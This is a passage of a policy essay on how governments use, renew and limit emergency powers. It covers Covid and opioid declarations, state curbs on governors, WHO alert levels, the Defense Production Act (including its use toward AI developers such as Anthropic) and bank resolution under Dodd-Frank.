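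Emergency authorizations for Covid products are only now ending. The FDA published a notice about them, *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026), as recently as January 2026. On June 29, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use. According to the FDA, the authorizations for tests, masks and other devices will end on December 26, 2026. Those for drugs and vaccines will last until June 29, 2027, more than four years after the section 319 emergency ended. This transition period is reasonable, since makers need time to win ordinary approval or withdraw their products. But it began only when the secretary acted, three years after the government let the section 319 emergency lapse.

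The immunity from lawsuits will last even longer. In December 2024, HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended it to December 31, 2029, almost ten years after the first Covid declaration. HHS argued that the country still needed to develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments. It also cited the role of pharmacies, where most Americans had received their Covid vaccines and tests. The declaration lets pharmacists give those vaccines even where state law would forbid it, so if it had lapsed, pharmacists in some places would have had to stop.

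That is a sensible reason to let pharmacists vaccinate people, but a weak one for doing so under an emergency law. A virus that keeps circulating will always pose some risk of a future emergency, so the "credible risk" test gives the secretary almost no occasion to end the declaration. Congress or the states could instead pass permanent laws on who may give a vaccine and who pays when it injures someone.

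### The opioid emergency

Acting Health Secretary Eric Hargan declared a section 319 emergency over opioids on October 26, 2017. By June 4, 2026, HHS had renewed it 35 times, under presidents of both parties. It is the longest-running public-health emergency in US history, according to ASPR.

The renewals have become a formality. The March 2026 renewal (ASPR, 2026) is a single sentence that cites the "continued consequences" of the crisis. It includes no number of deaths, no goal and no account of how the government used its powers over the previous 90 days.

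The emergency has continued through large changes in the death toll. When Kennedy renewed it in March 2025, overdose deaths had fallen by 25.5 percent in a year, according to the National Association of Counties' *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis*. About 150 people were still dying of overdoses every day. ASPR puts opioid deaths in 2024 at more than 56,000. By October 2026, *Overdose Deaths Declining* (Andres and Bretan, 2026) reported that a trend that had long looked "relentlessly grim" was beginning to change.

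The statute allows the secretary to renew the declaration for as long as a public-health emergency continues to exist, and most people would agree that 56,000 deaths a year meets that standard. ASPR also says that the renewals preserve useful flexibility and help agencies coordinate. But the opioid crisis is no longer sudden, and Congress has had more than eight years to write ordinary laws for it. The flexibility may not have mattered much either. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that officials had used three of the 17 authorities the declaration made available.

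In practice, the opioid declaration is part of a long-term program that needs a signature every 90 days. Renewing it routinely has probably done little damage, because section 319 mostly lets officials spend money and hire people, and few object to either. Routine renewal would be much more serious with a stronger power. An official who could renew a 90-day shutdown order 35 times could keep an AI company's product shut down for almost nine years without the legislature voting on a ban. Short terms prevent this only if somebody has to justify each renewal. A law could require the official to publish current figures every time, or require a vote after the second or third renewal.

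### How the states cut emergency powers

Governors and local health officers, not these federal declarations, closed schools and ordered people to stay at home. They acted under state law, and state legislatures responded by cutting those officials' powers. Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public-health authority by September 2021. In March 2023 the Washington Post counted at least 30, nearly all with Republican legislatures. The laws vary widely in strength, so a state's inclusion in these counts does not mean its governor lost the power to respond to an epidemic.

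Some states limited how long a governor's emergency orders can last. In 2021, Kentucky's legislature overrode a veto to limit many emergency orders to 30 days unless lawmakers extend them. Other states moved decisions from health officers to politicians. Montana, for example, let elected local officials change or cancel health orders. Still others banned particular measures in advance, such as North Dakota, which barred state officials from requiring masks.

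Courts also removed powers. Michigan's legislature refused to extend the state's emergency beyond April 30, 2020, but Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under a 1945 law that set no time limit on emergencies. In October, the state's supreme court struck down that law 4–3 because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power.

Pennsylvania lawmakers passed a resolution in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's Covid emergency, but the state supreme court held that the resolution had to go to Wolf, who could veto it. Congress had faced the same obstacle after *Chadha*. The legislature then proposed constitutional amendments, which voters narrowly approved in May 2021. Under the amendments, an emergency ends after 21 days unless lawmakers extend it, and a simple majority of lawmakers can end it sooner without the governor's signature. Lawmakers ended the Covid emergency within weeks.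 An opioid emergency that Wolf had kept going since January 2018 lapsed in August 2021 because the legislature did not extend it.

There is little direct evidence on how these cuts have affected health, because most of them came after the first and deadliest year of the pandemic and no comparable epidemic has occurred since. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2023 study in *The Lancet* by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, which compared the states' pandemic records. States with more protective mandates tended to have fewer infections, and states with higher vaccination rates tended to have lower death rates. So a ban on mandates could plausibly lead to more illness in a future epidemic, but the study doesn't show how much, and states that chose mandates also differed in other ways.

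Short limits seem to do little harm in short emergencies. When a section of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, declared an emergency and reopened the road in 12 days, within the amendment's 21-day limit. A long epidemic would be a harder test, because the governor would have to win a vote every few weeks while the facts were still in dispute.

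### What the cuts repaired, and what they broke

Supporters of the cuts have a good argument. Many state emergency laws suited floods and hurricanes, when a governor needs unusual powers for a few weeks and nobody has time to debate. In 2020, governors used the same laws for many months to decide which businesses could open and how many people could attend church. Legislatures normally make those decisions, and most of them could meet by the summer. Some Democrats shared the complaint. In March 2021, New York's Democratic legislature took back extra powers it had given Governor Andrew Cuomo, also a Democrat, a year earlier.

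This argument supports the time limits and the legislative votes much better than it supports the bans. A time limit leaves every measure available but changes who must approve them. When a state bans mask requirements in advance, its officials can't impose them even in an epidemic much deadlier than Covid unless the legislature first changes the law. The state then has to legislate during the crisis, which standby powers are meant to avoid.

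The Uniform Law Commission, whose state-appointed members draft laws that any state can adopt, tried to fix these statutes with its Model Public-Health-Emergency Authority Act of 2023. The model act still lets the governor declare an emergency, so the state can act quickly. But it defines more clearly what a governor may order, limits how long declarations last and requires the governor to publicly explain the reasons for them. Those explanations give lawmakers and judges something specific to dispute, which the one-sentence opioid renewals do not.

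The model act cannot settle the political argument, however. A legislature that distrusts its governor may want a veto over each order, while one that trusts its governor may see no reason to change the law. The commission chose to call it a model act, which states are free to adapt. That freedom makes the act easier to adopt, but it also lets a legislature drop the parts that restrain the executive or the parts that empower it.

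### A level between nothing and full alarm

International health law had a different defect, in that it provided only one level of alert. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides, after consulting an expert committee, whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten to spread disease to other countries and potentially require a coordinated response. The declaration lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments.

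The lack of a level between no emergency and a full declaration mattered in January 2020. WHO's committee met on January 22 and 23 and split over whether to advise declaring the new coronavirus an emergency. Some members thought it was too early for a declaration, which can lead governments to close borders and punish the country that reported the outbreak. The committee complained that the choice was "binary" and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later, on January 30. On March 11 the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, and many people took this as the real alarm, although "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations.

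In June 2024, governments amended the regulations to add a level above the existing one, the "pandemic emergency". It covers an international emergency over a communicable disease that is spreading widely within many countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also require faster and broader international action. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them, which do not include the United States. The new level gives legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which caused confusion in March 2020, but it does not help a committee that is unsure whether to raise any alarm at all. The United States had proposed an intermediate alert in 2022, and negotiators discussed an "early action alert", but the final text includes neither.

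More alert levels would not help if they measured the wrong thing. WHO's former six-phase scale for influenza tracked how far a virus had spread but not how severe it was. In June 2009 WHO declared the highest phase for swine flu, which turned out to be mild for most patients, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger.

American law already has something like a middle level, because a PREP Act declaration needs only a credible risk of an emergency. In May 2026, WHO reported eight cases of Andes virus, three of them fatal, among people from a cruise ship in the Atlantic. The virus can spread between people and had no approved treatment or vaccine. The United States brought 18 passengers home. In HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), Kennedy granted immunity for experimental treatments that patients took voluntarily. The declaration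 covered only people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts, and was due to end on July 18. ASPR's list, which runs to July 10, shows no section 319 emergency for the virus.

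## How the Defense Production Act is used, lapses and is renewed

Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act can be used without a declared emergency. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to direct metals and factory time to the military. Later administrations have used it for everything from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Officials therefore have far more practice with it than with most extraordinary powers, but they now also use it for ordinary economic policy.

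### Three titles and few triggers

Only Titles I, III and VII remain of the act's original seven. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, as the Korean War ended. They had authorized the government to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit.

Under Title I, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities, or make a firm accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work, after deciding that this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has widened the definition of national defense to include energy production, space, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A stricter test applies only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must then find that the material is scarce,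 critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Title III lets the government lend to firms, guarantee their loans, buy their products, promise to buy them later or pay subsidies, usually after the president determines that the goods are essential. In April 2026, for example, President Trump determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A declared emergency matters under this title mainly because it removes checks. The president must normally notify Congress before making loans or guarantees that add up to more than $50 million, but may skip the notice during a national emergency. Read literally, that exception always applies, since dozens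 of emergencies are in force at any time.

Title VII contains various other powers, including powers to demand information from businesses and to block foreign takeovers. It also allows competitors to make agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law. This power does have a trigger, though a weak one. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026, Trump found that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). A president could probably have made that finding in any year. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said the aim was to let suppliers work together on shortages and "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). A government that wanted rival AI developers to pool their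 safety findings might try the same route.

### From agency to supplier

Officials use the act most often to place rated orders, which are contracts that a firm must put ahead of its other business. Suppose the Army needs guidance units for a missile. Its contracting officer marks the contract "DO-A2", where "DO" is the ordinary priority rating and "A2" stands for missiles. The officer adds a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense. The officer doesn't have to ask the president, because a standing executive order delegates Title I powers to six departments. The Commerce Department, which runs the system for most industrial goods, has authorized the Pentagon to place ratings itself.

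The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing. If it sells guidance units and can deliver on time, it generally must accept, and it may not charge more than it charges other buyers. If it cannot meet the date, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item.

After accepting the order, the supplier checks it against its production schedule. Often it can fill both military and civilian orders on time, and the rating changes nothing. If it can't, an airline's order for similar units has to wait. The supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for chips and gyroscopes, so the priority extends to companies that have never dealt with the Army. The airline will have trouble suing over the delay, because the act shields firms from liability for complying.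 Willfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. For a few programs of the highest importance, the Pentagon uses a "DX" rating, which takes precedence over "DO".

The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, in peace as well as war. Civilian agencies place far fewer. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal disaster agency FEMA, placed a little over a thousand in 2018, many of them for hurricane recovery.

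### What routine use preserves and what it blurs

The Pentagon places so many rated orders that it doesn't need to relearn the procedure in a crisis. Its contracting officers know the forms, and its suppliers know what a rating requires. The Commerce Department has also had decades to revise rules that turned out to be unclear, such as those on when a firm may refuse an order.

Title I also contains an allocation power, which the government used in the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The government has barely used it since, according to the former military appeals judge James Baker, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The wording is very broad, but hardly any court has had a reason to decide how far it reaches, so lawyers are much less sure of this power than of the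 one in Title I that officials use every day.

One department's experience with the act does not necessarily help another. When Covid-19 arrived, health officials had given very few orders a priority rating under the act, and some members of Congress complained that the Trump administration was slow to invoke it. This is only weak evidence that inexperience caused the delay, because the White House was also reluctant to compel private firms. Both the Trump and Biden administrations later used the act for vaccines and medical supplies.

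Routine use weakens the idea that the act is for exceptional times. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose way to subsidize favored industries. President Biden used it to support clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. On October 22, 2026, President Trump invoked it for oil exploration, production and refining in a memorandum that named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

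Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

The benefit and the drawback of regular use, however, come largely from different titles. Officials keep their skills by placing rated orders under Title I, most of which are small, military and uncontroversial. The line between emergency and ordinary policy has blurred mostly under Title III, where a president can direct money to an industry by calling it essential to defense. A law should therefore be able to give officials much of this practice without blurring the line much, by letting them use its milder powers regularly and keeping its strong powers behind a real trigger. The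 Defense Production Act doesn't do this, because the government can use the Act's strongest powers on a firm after the same vague finding that allows its mildest ones.

### More than fifty renewals

Most of the act has always been subject to a sunset clause. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress let the harshest powers expire, as the clause's supporters would hope. Since then, Congress has mostly extended the act. By February 2026, the Congressional Research Service had counted at least 53 extensions since 1950, about one every 17 months. It also identified two lapses in the past forty years.

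The first of these lapses lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the Gulf War without the act. The Pentagon managed because older laws also let the president put military orders first. President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order relying on them in January 1991, days before the air campaign began.

The second lapse began on October 1, 2025, when federal funding also ran out and much of the government shut down. It ended on November 12 with the law that reopened the government. During those six weeks, officials could not use the act to rate a new order or make a firm accept one. They also could not sign new loans or purchase commitments under Title III, or use Title VII to compel firms to answer questions about their production. Contracts from before the lapse stayed valid. A few sections never expire, including those on foreign takeovers, agreements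 among competitors and the liability shield.

The Pentagon could again turn to the older laws for its own supplies. But those laws cover the armed forces, so FEMA and the health department had no similar substitute. If a hurricane had wrecked a city's power supply that October, FEMA could not have used the act to move its order for generators ahead of a retailer's. The lapse's practical effect is hard to judge because the shutdown had already stopped much government purchasing.

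The two endings also had different causes. In 1953 Congress no longer wanted the powers, while in 2025 hardly anyone had proposed abolishing the act, and it expired because Congress was fighting over the budget. A sunset clause removes the power on the date in the statute, whatever Congress's reason for not renewing it, and even if an emergency begins the next morning.

Congress has since extended the act for a few months at a time.

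| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Annual defense law passed in 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The last of these, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, is the reason Trump could still invoke the Defense Production Act for petroleum in October. The Senate passed it 90–6 on August 8 and the House 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The extension is one sentence, section 2004 in the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026). It replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and sits between provisions on food aid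 and on fees for regulating chemicals.

A sunset clause is supposed to renew lawmakers' consent as well as the law's authority, but a vote on a whole government funding bill is very weak evidence of what members think of section 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, extending the act for five or six years saves legislative work, while a stopgap gives members more time to debate changes. Each stopgap also sets another deadline for Congress to miss, and firms cannot be sure that Title III money will still be available when they are ready to build. Still, the deadlines gave a House committee a reason to write the first of this year's serious proposals to change the act.

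### The 2023 order on reporting by AI developers

Biden applied the act to AI companies in October 2023, before any deadline prompted Congress to revise it. One section of his Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies were to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

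Biden relied on Title VII, which allows the government to gather information about industry. The Commerce Department had used that authority for decades to survey manufacturers about their capacity and suppliers. Title VII did not require a declared emergency, so Biden could use a law best known for wartime production to create a standing duty without declaring an emergency over AI.

Republicans called this overreach. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to get goods made, and that a president was using it to start regulating a technology Congress had not chosen to regulate. Supporters could answer that the government cannot plan to use AI for defense without knowing which companies have the most capable systems and whether a foreign state could steal them. That is a good argument for reports on computing clusters and the security of model weights, but a weaker one for reports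 on whether a chatbot can be made to give dangerous advice. Those reports have more to do with public safety than with industrial capacity, although the two overlap if the advice is about building a weapon.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the companies' duty to report after less than fifteen months. No court had decided whether the act allowed the president to impose that duty. Because it rested on one president's reading of an old statute, the next president could end it on his own.

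### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

The Trump administration then threatened to use a much stronger part of the act. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract that barred using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

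Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought that Hegseth probably meant Title I, and argued that its reach depends on what the government demands. Few lawyers would dispute an order giving the Pentagon priority over other customers for Claude, which Anthropic already sells. Officials routinely use ratings this way, including for software. The law is much less clear if the Pentagon wants something Anthropic does not sell. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the act can force a firm to accept a contract for a product it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly. The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker, since they normally let a firm refuse an order for an item it does not supply.

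Hegseth's demand seems to have fallen between these cases. The Pentagon apparently wanted the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, because nobody would have to change the model. It could also cite the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government, but neither side had a sure case.

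The government would have a harder time defending an order to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could argue from the act's text, which defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. But an order to Anthropic to retrain the model would invite an objection under the major questions doctrine, which three justices had applied to Trump's emergency tariffs four days before Hegseth's meeting.

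The closest precedent for forcing a company to retrain an AI model is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, concluding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. An order to remove a model's restrictions might also be compelled speech under the First Amendment, if a company expresses its values in deciding how the model behaves. Courts have not settled whether training decisions count as expression.

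A company in Anthropic's position has little time to contest an order. Because disobedience is a crime, its safest course is to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Hegseth may not have needed to win in court, since, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is a drawback of leaving a strong power available without a trigger. When an official can invoke it in any contract dispute, it affects negotiations even if nobody issues an order.

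The threat also fit poorly with the Pentagon's position that Anthropic might be a risk to the military's supply chain, since it is hard to believe both that a company's product is too dangerous to buy and that the government must force the company to sell it. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

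Neither AI episode involved switching a model off, and the act would be a poor basis for doing so. Its main powers let the government make firms produce things, deliver them sooner or disclose information. An official might try to use the allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a dangerous model by arguing that defense needed it more. But that power has hardly ever been used, and Congress did not have this purpose in mind. The government's later order against Anthropic relied on export-control law instead.

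### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would add emergency triggers to Title I and extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as letting the president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency the president has declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public-health emergency under section 319.

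The main argument for this is that the power to compel a firm should require more than an official's opinion about national defense. A public declaration would give the firm a specific claim to contest. Hegseth, for instance, could not have threatened Anthropic on his own, because the president would first have had to identify an emergency that removing limits from a contract would help address.

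But the restriction may be weaker than it sounds, because the triggers are easy to meet. The national emergencies already in force would count, and so would the opioid emergency. The bill does require officials to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so they could not cite the emergency behind the Iran sanctions to put their orders for computer chips ahead of other customers' orders. A judge would have to decide how closely the use of the powers must relate to the emergency.

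If the triggers really covered all of Title I, they would also disrupt routine military purchasing. The Pentagon places 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary supplies and with no emergency to cite. Either it would have to stop placing those orders, and its staff would lose the practice that makes the system work, or the president would have to declare an emergency over military supply and renew it indefinitely. The second option would create another permanent emergency, which would defeat the reform's purpose of separating emergencies from ordinary policy.

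The bill's wording suggests that its drafters may have intended something narrower. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a version, submitted by Davidson in June, that places the triggers in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, alongside the existing findings about scarcity and hardship. On that reading, both routine military ratings and a demand aimed at one company could proceed without an emergency, since making Anthropic change its contract with the Pentagon would not control the general distribution of a material. The triggers would restrain wartime-style rationing, which presidents almost never attempt, but would do little to limit a threat like the one made in February 2026.

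The same version has some limits that are easier to rely on. It would end government control over the general distribution of a civilian material after a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reports to Congress that defense requires it. It would also delete the words "or appropriate" from the basic test for Title I, so an order would have to be necessary to national defense. That change would apply to every rated order, including one to an AI company, though courts tend to defer to officials about what defense requires.

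Other provisions would let agencies waive or revise their own rules to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, a category that could well include advanced AI. One of the first rules they drop might be the one that lets a firm refuse an order for something it does not supply. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. The increase matters little to a large AI company, which would worry more about the possible prison term for its executives.

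Under Title III, the bill would move several decisions from the president to agency officials and the manager of the act's fund. It would improve oversight by abolishing the emergency exception that now lets a president skip notices to Congress about loans and guarantees. But it would also double the threshold for notices to $100 million, and Congress would no longer have to pass a law before the government could make larger purchases or pay larger subsidies. The government could not hold 15 percent or more of a company's shares through purchases under the act. Overall, Congress would see somewhat more of the spending but have fewer chances to stop it.

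The committee sent H.R. 7688 to the full House on April 15, 2026. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In June, Davidson tried to attach the text to the annual defense bill by amendment, which is also how Congress extended the act last December. The House passed its version of the defense bill over the summer, but the trade group ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* predicted no vote on a compromise with the Senate until after the November elections. Unless Congress passes an extension by December 11, most of the act will lapse again, thirteen months after the last lapse ended.

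## How bank regulators prepare for takeovers they rarely carry out

To prepare for taking over a giant financial company, bank regulators rely on written plans, exercises and debt that firms must issue in advance. They can't stay practiced through regular use, as Pentagon officials do by placing rated orders every day, because such companies seldom fail. US regulators have never used the main power they are preparing to use, which Congress created in 2010.

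### Why bankruptcy was too slow in 2008

American officials have plenty of experience with smaller bank failures. Zhang (2026) reports in *Too Scared to Use* that more than 3,500 banks have failed since 1933, and that only five of those years had no failures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning. Officials have handled national bank failures outside the bankruptcy courts since the late 1800s, according to the Cleveland Fed (2011).

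In 2008 the FDIC could do this only for insured banks. It had no authority over the investment bank Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG, so the government had to choose between bankruptcy and a bailout. Bankruptcy freezes most of a company's debts while a judge and the creditors work out a plan. That can work for an airline, which can keep flying in the meantime, but a large financial firm borrows much of its money overnight, and its lenders stop renewing their loans when it files. US law also exempts many derivatives and short-term loans from the freeze, so trading partners can cancel their contracts and sell the collateral at once.

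Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day, the government rescued AIG, and a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share. Investors began pulling out of similar funds. Lehman's creditors did not receive their first payments under the bankruptcy plan until April 2012.

### Three keys and a 24-hour review

Congress responded with the Orderly Liquidation Authority, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company that is not an insured bank, such as the parent company of a banking group. Several bodies must agree to activate it, which officials call the "Three Keys" process, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023).

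For most companies, a takeover first needs recommendations from the Federal Reserve's board and the FDIC's board. Each board must vote for it by two-thirds, which means five of seven Fed governors and four of five FDIC directors when every seat is filled. If the company is mainly a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) votes in the FDIC's place, also by two-thirds, as PolicyRisk's *Systemic Risk Determination* (2026) sets out. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office acts in the FDIC's place.

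The recommendation must address eight points, including whether the company is in default or close to it, how its failure would affect financial stability, whether a private rescue is likely, and why bankruptcy would not work. The third approval must come from the treasury secretary, who makes a separate determination after consulting the president.

The secretary then asks the company's directors to consent. The act protects directors who agree in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors. If they refuse, the secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal, and the judge has 24 hours to rule. The judge may consider only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the firm is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. The judge can't review whether the firm's failure would threaten the economy. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the petition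 succeeds automatically.

The FDIC can run the receivership for up to three years, plus two one-year extensions to finish litigation. It prefers to take over only the parent company. It would move the parent's assets into a temporary "bridge" company and leave shareholders and many creditors to bear the losses. The subsidiaries, including the banks that people use, would stay open.

A bridge company needs cash that private lenders may not provide in a panic, so the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. In the first 30 days it can generally borrow up to 10 percent of the company's assets, or $80 billion for a company with $800 billion. After that, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC repays the loan by selling what the company owns. If that isn't enough, it must recover extra payments it made to favored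 creditors and then charge other large financial companies. By 2023 the FDIC had still not written the required rule on those charges, because officials reasoned they would need it only after a failure.

No treasury secretary has ever used the authority, and the agencies have not settled how to apply the part of the trigger that concerns whether a company is "in default or in danger of default". After reviewing Title II, the U.S. Treasury (2018) asked the agencies to define this condition more clearly. Five years later, the inspector general found that they had not agreed on how to define it.

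### Plans, debt and rehearsals

Preparation begins with resolution plans, usually called living wills. Bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets must regularly explain to the Fed and the FDIC how they could fail without causing a wider crisis. If the regulators reject a plan, the company normally has 90 days to fix it, and it can face tougher rules if it doesn't. Insured banks with at least $100 billion in assets file separate plans with the FDIC.

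A holding company's living will must show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy, although Title II exists for cases in which bankruptcy would be too dangerous. FDIC staff must therefore adapt the companies' plans into their own takeover strategies. The living wills are still useful because they show which legal entity owns what and which services would cause damage if they stopped. A similar plan for an AI developer could list the hospitals and utilities that depend on its models, so that an official ordering a shutdown would know what else it would disrupt.

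The largest banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, $80 billion in deposits, $12 billion in loss-absorbing bonds and $8 billion in shareholders' equity. If it loses $10 billion, the shareholders lose their entire $8 billion and the bondholders lose the other $2 billion. Regulators turn the remaining $10 billion of bonds into shares, so the bondholders own a bank with $90 billion in assets, $80 billion in deposits and $10 billion in equity. This is called a bail-in. The depositors lose nothing, and the government doesn't have to supply the new capital. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set a standard for such debt at the largest global banks in 2015.

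Regulators watch the companies for signs of trouble. The FDIC's draft framework for a takeover has eight phases and 64 main actions. After a serious loss, officials would form a response team. If the company's condition worsened, they would contact foreign regulators, send staff to its offices and begin choosing a chief executive for the bridge company. Most of this would happen before anyone voted to activate Title II.

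The foreign regulators matter because a badly timed closure can spread losses abroad. In June 1974, German officials closed Herstatt, a small bank with a large currency business, in the middle of the working day. Herstatt had received payment for its currency trades but had not yet paid out its side, so banks in New York were left without the money it owed them. Each of the largest global banks now has a crisis management group in which its home regulator plans with foreign regulators. Since 2016, senior officials from the United States, Britain and the euro area's banking union have also rehearsed decisions together.

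### What reviewers found at the FDIC

In 2023, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had made progress in planning for takeovers of the biggest US banks but had not finished. The FDIC had divided a takeover into 15 areas of work, such as valuation and claims, but had not completed a standard guide for any of them. It had not adapted its framework for insurers or securities brokers, and it had no plan for several giant companies failing at once, as nearly happened in 2008.

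The division in charge was also short of staff and wanted at least 30 more people to help plan for individual companies. In 2020 and 2021, it lost about one person for every two it hired. In the legal division, 39 percent of staff were already eligible to retire in 2022. This made the missing guides a more serious problem, because much of the knowledge would be lost if they retired.

The FDIC had neglected Title II partly because its staff were busy with related work that had deadlines. In 2015 and 2016, most of the staff in the responsible office were reviewing companies' living wills, including those of 122 smaller bank holding companies. From 2020 to 2022, managers again moved staff off Title II work, this time to plan for failures of regional banks, which they thought more likely.

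They were right about the risk, but the work was not done in time. Three large regional banks failed in spring 2023, and the inspector general later concluded that the FDIC had been ill-prepared, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The agency had too few people, inadequate technology and poor coordination between divisions. Managers also skipped parts of their own emergency contracting process because they thought the crisis called for "maximum flexibility", according to RegReport's *Proper contract oversight thwarted by agency's lack of compliance with own policies* (2025).

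The FDIC accepted all 17 recommendations on Title II in *FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority*, a report by its Office of Inspector General, and promised to carry them out by the end of 2025. The report's entry on a federal oversight website still lists some as open, including those on procedures and regular training.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the systemic risk exception

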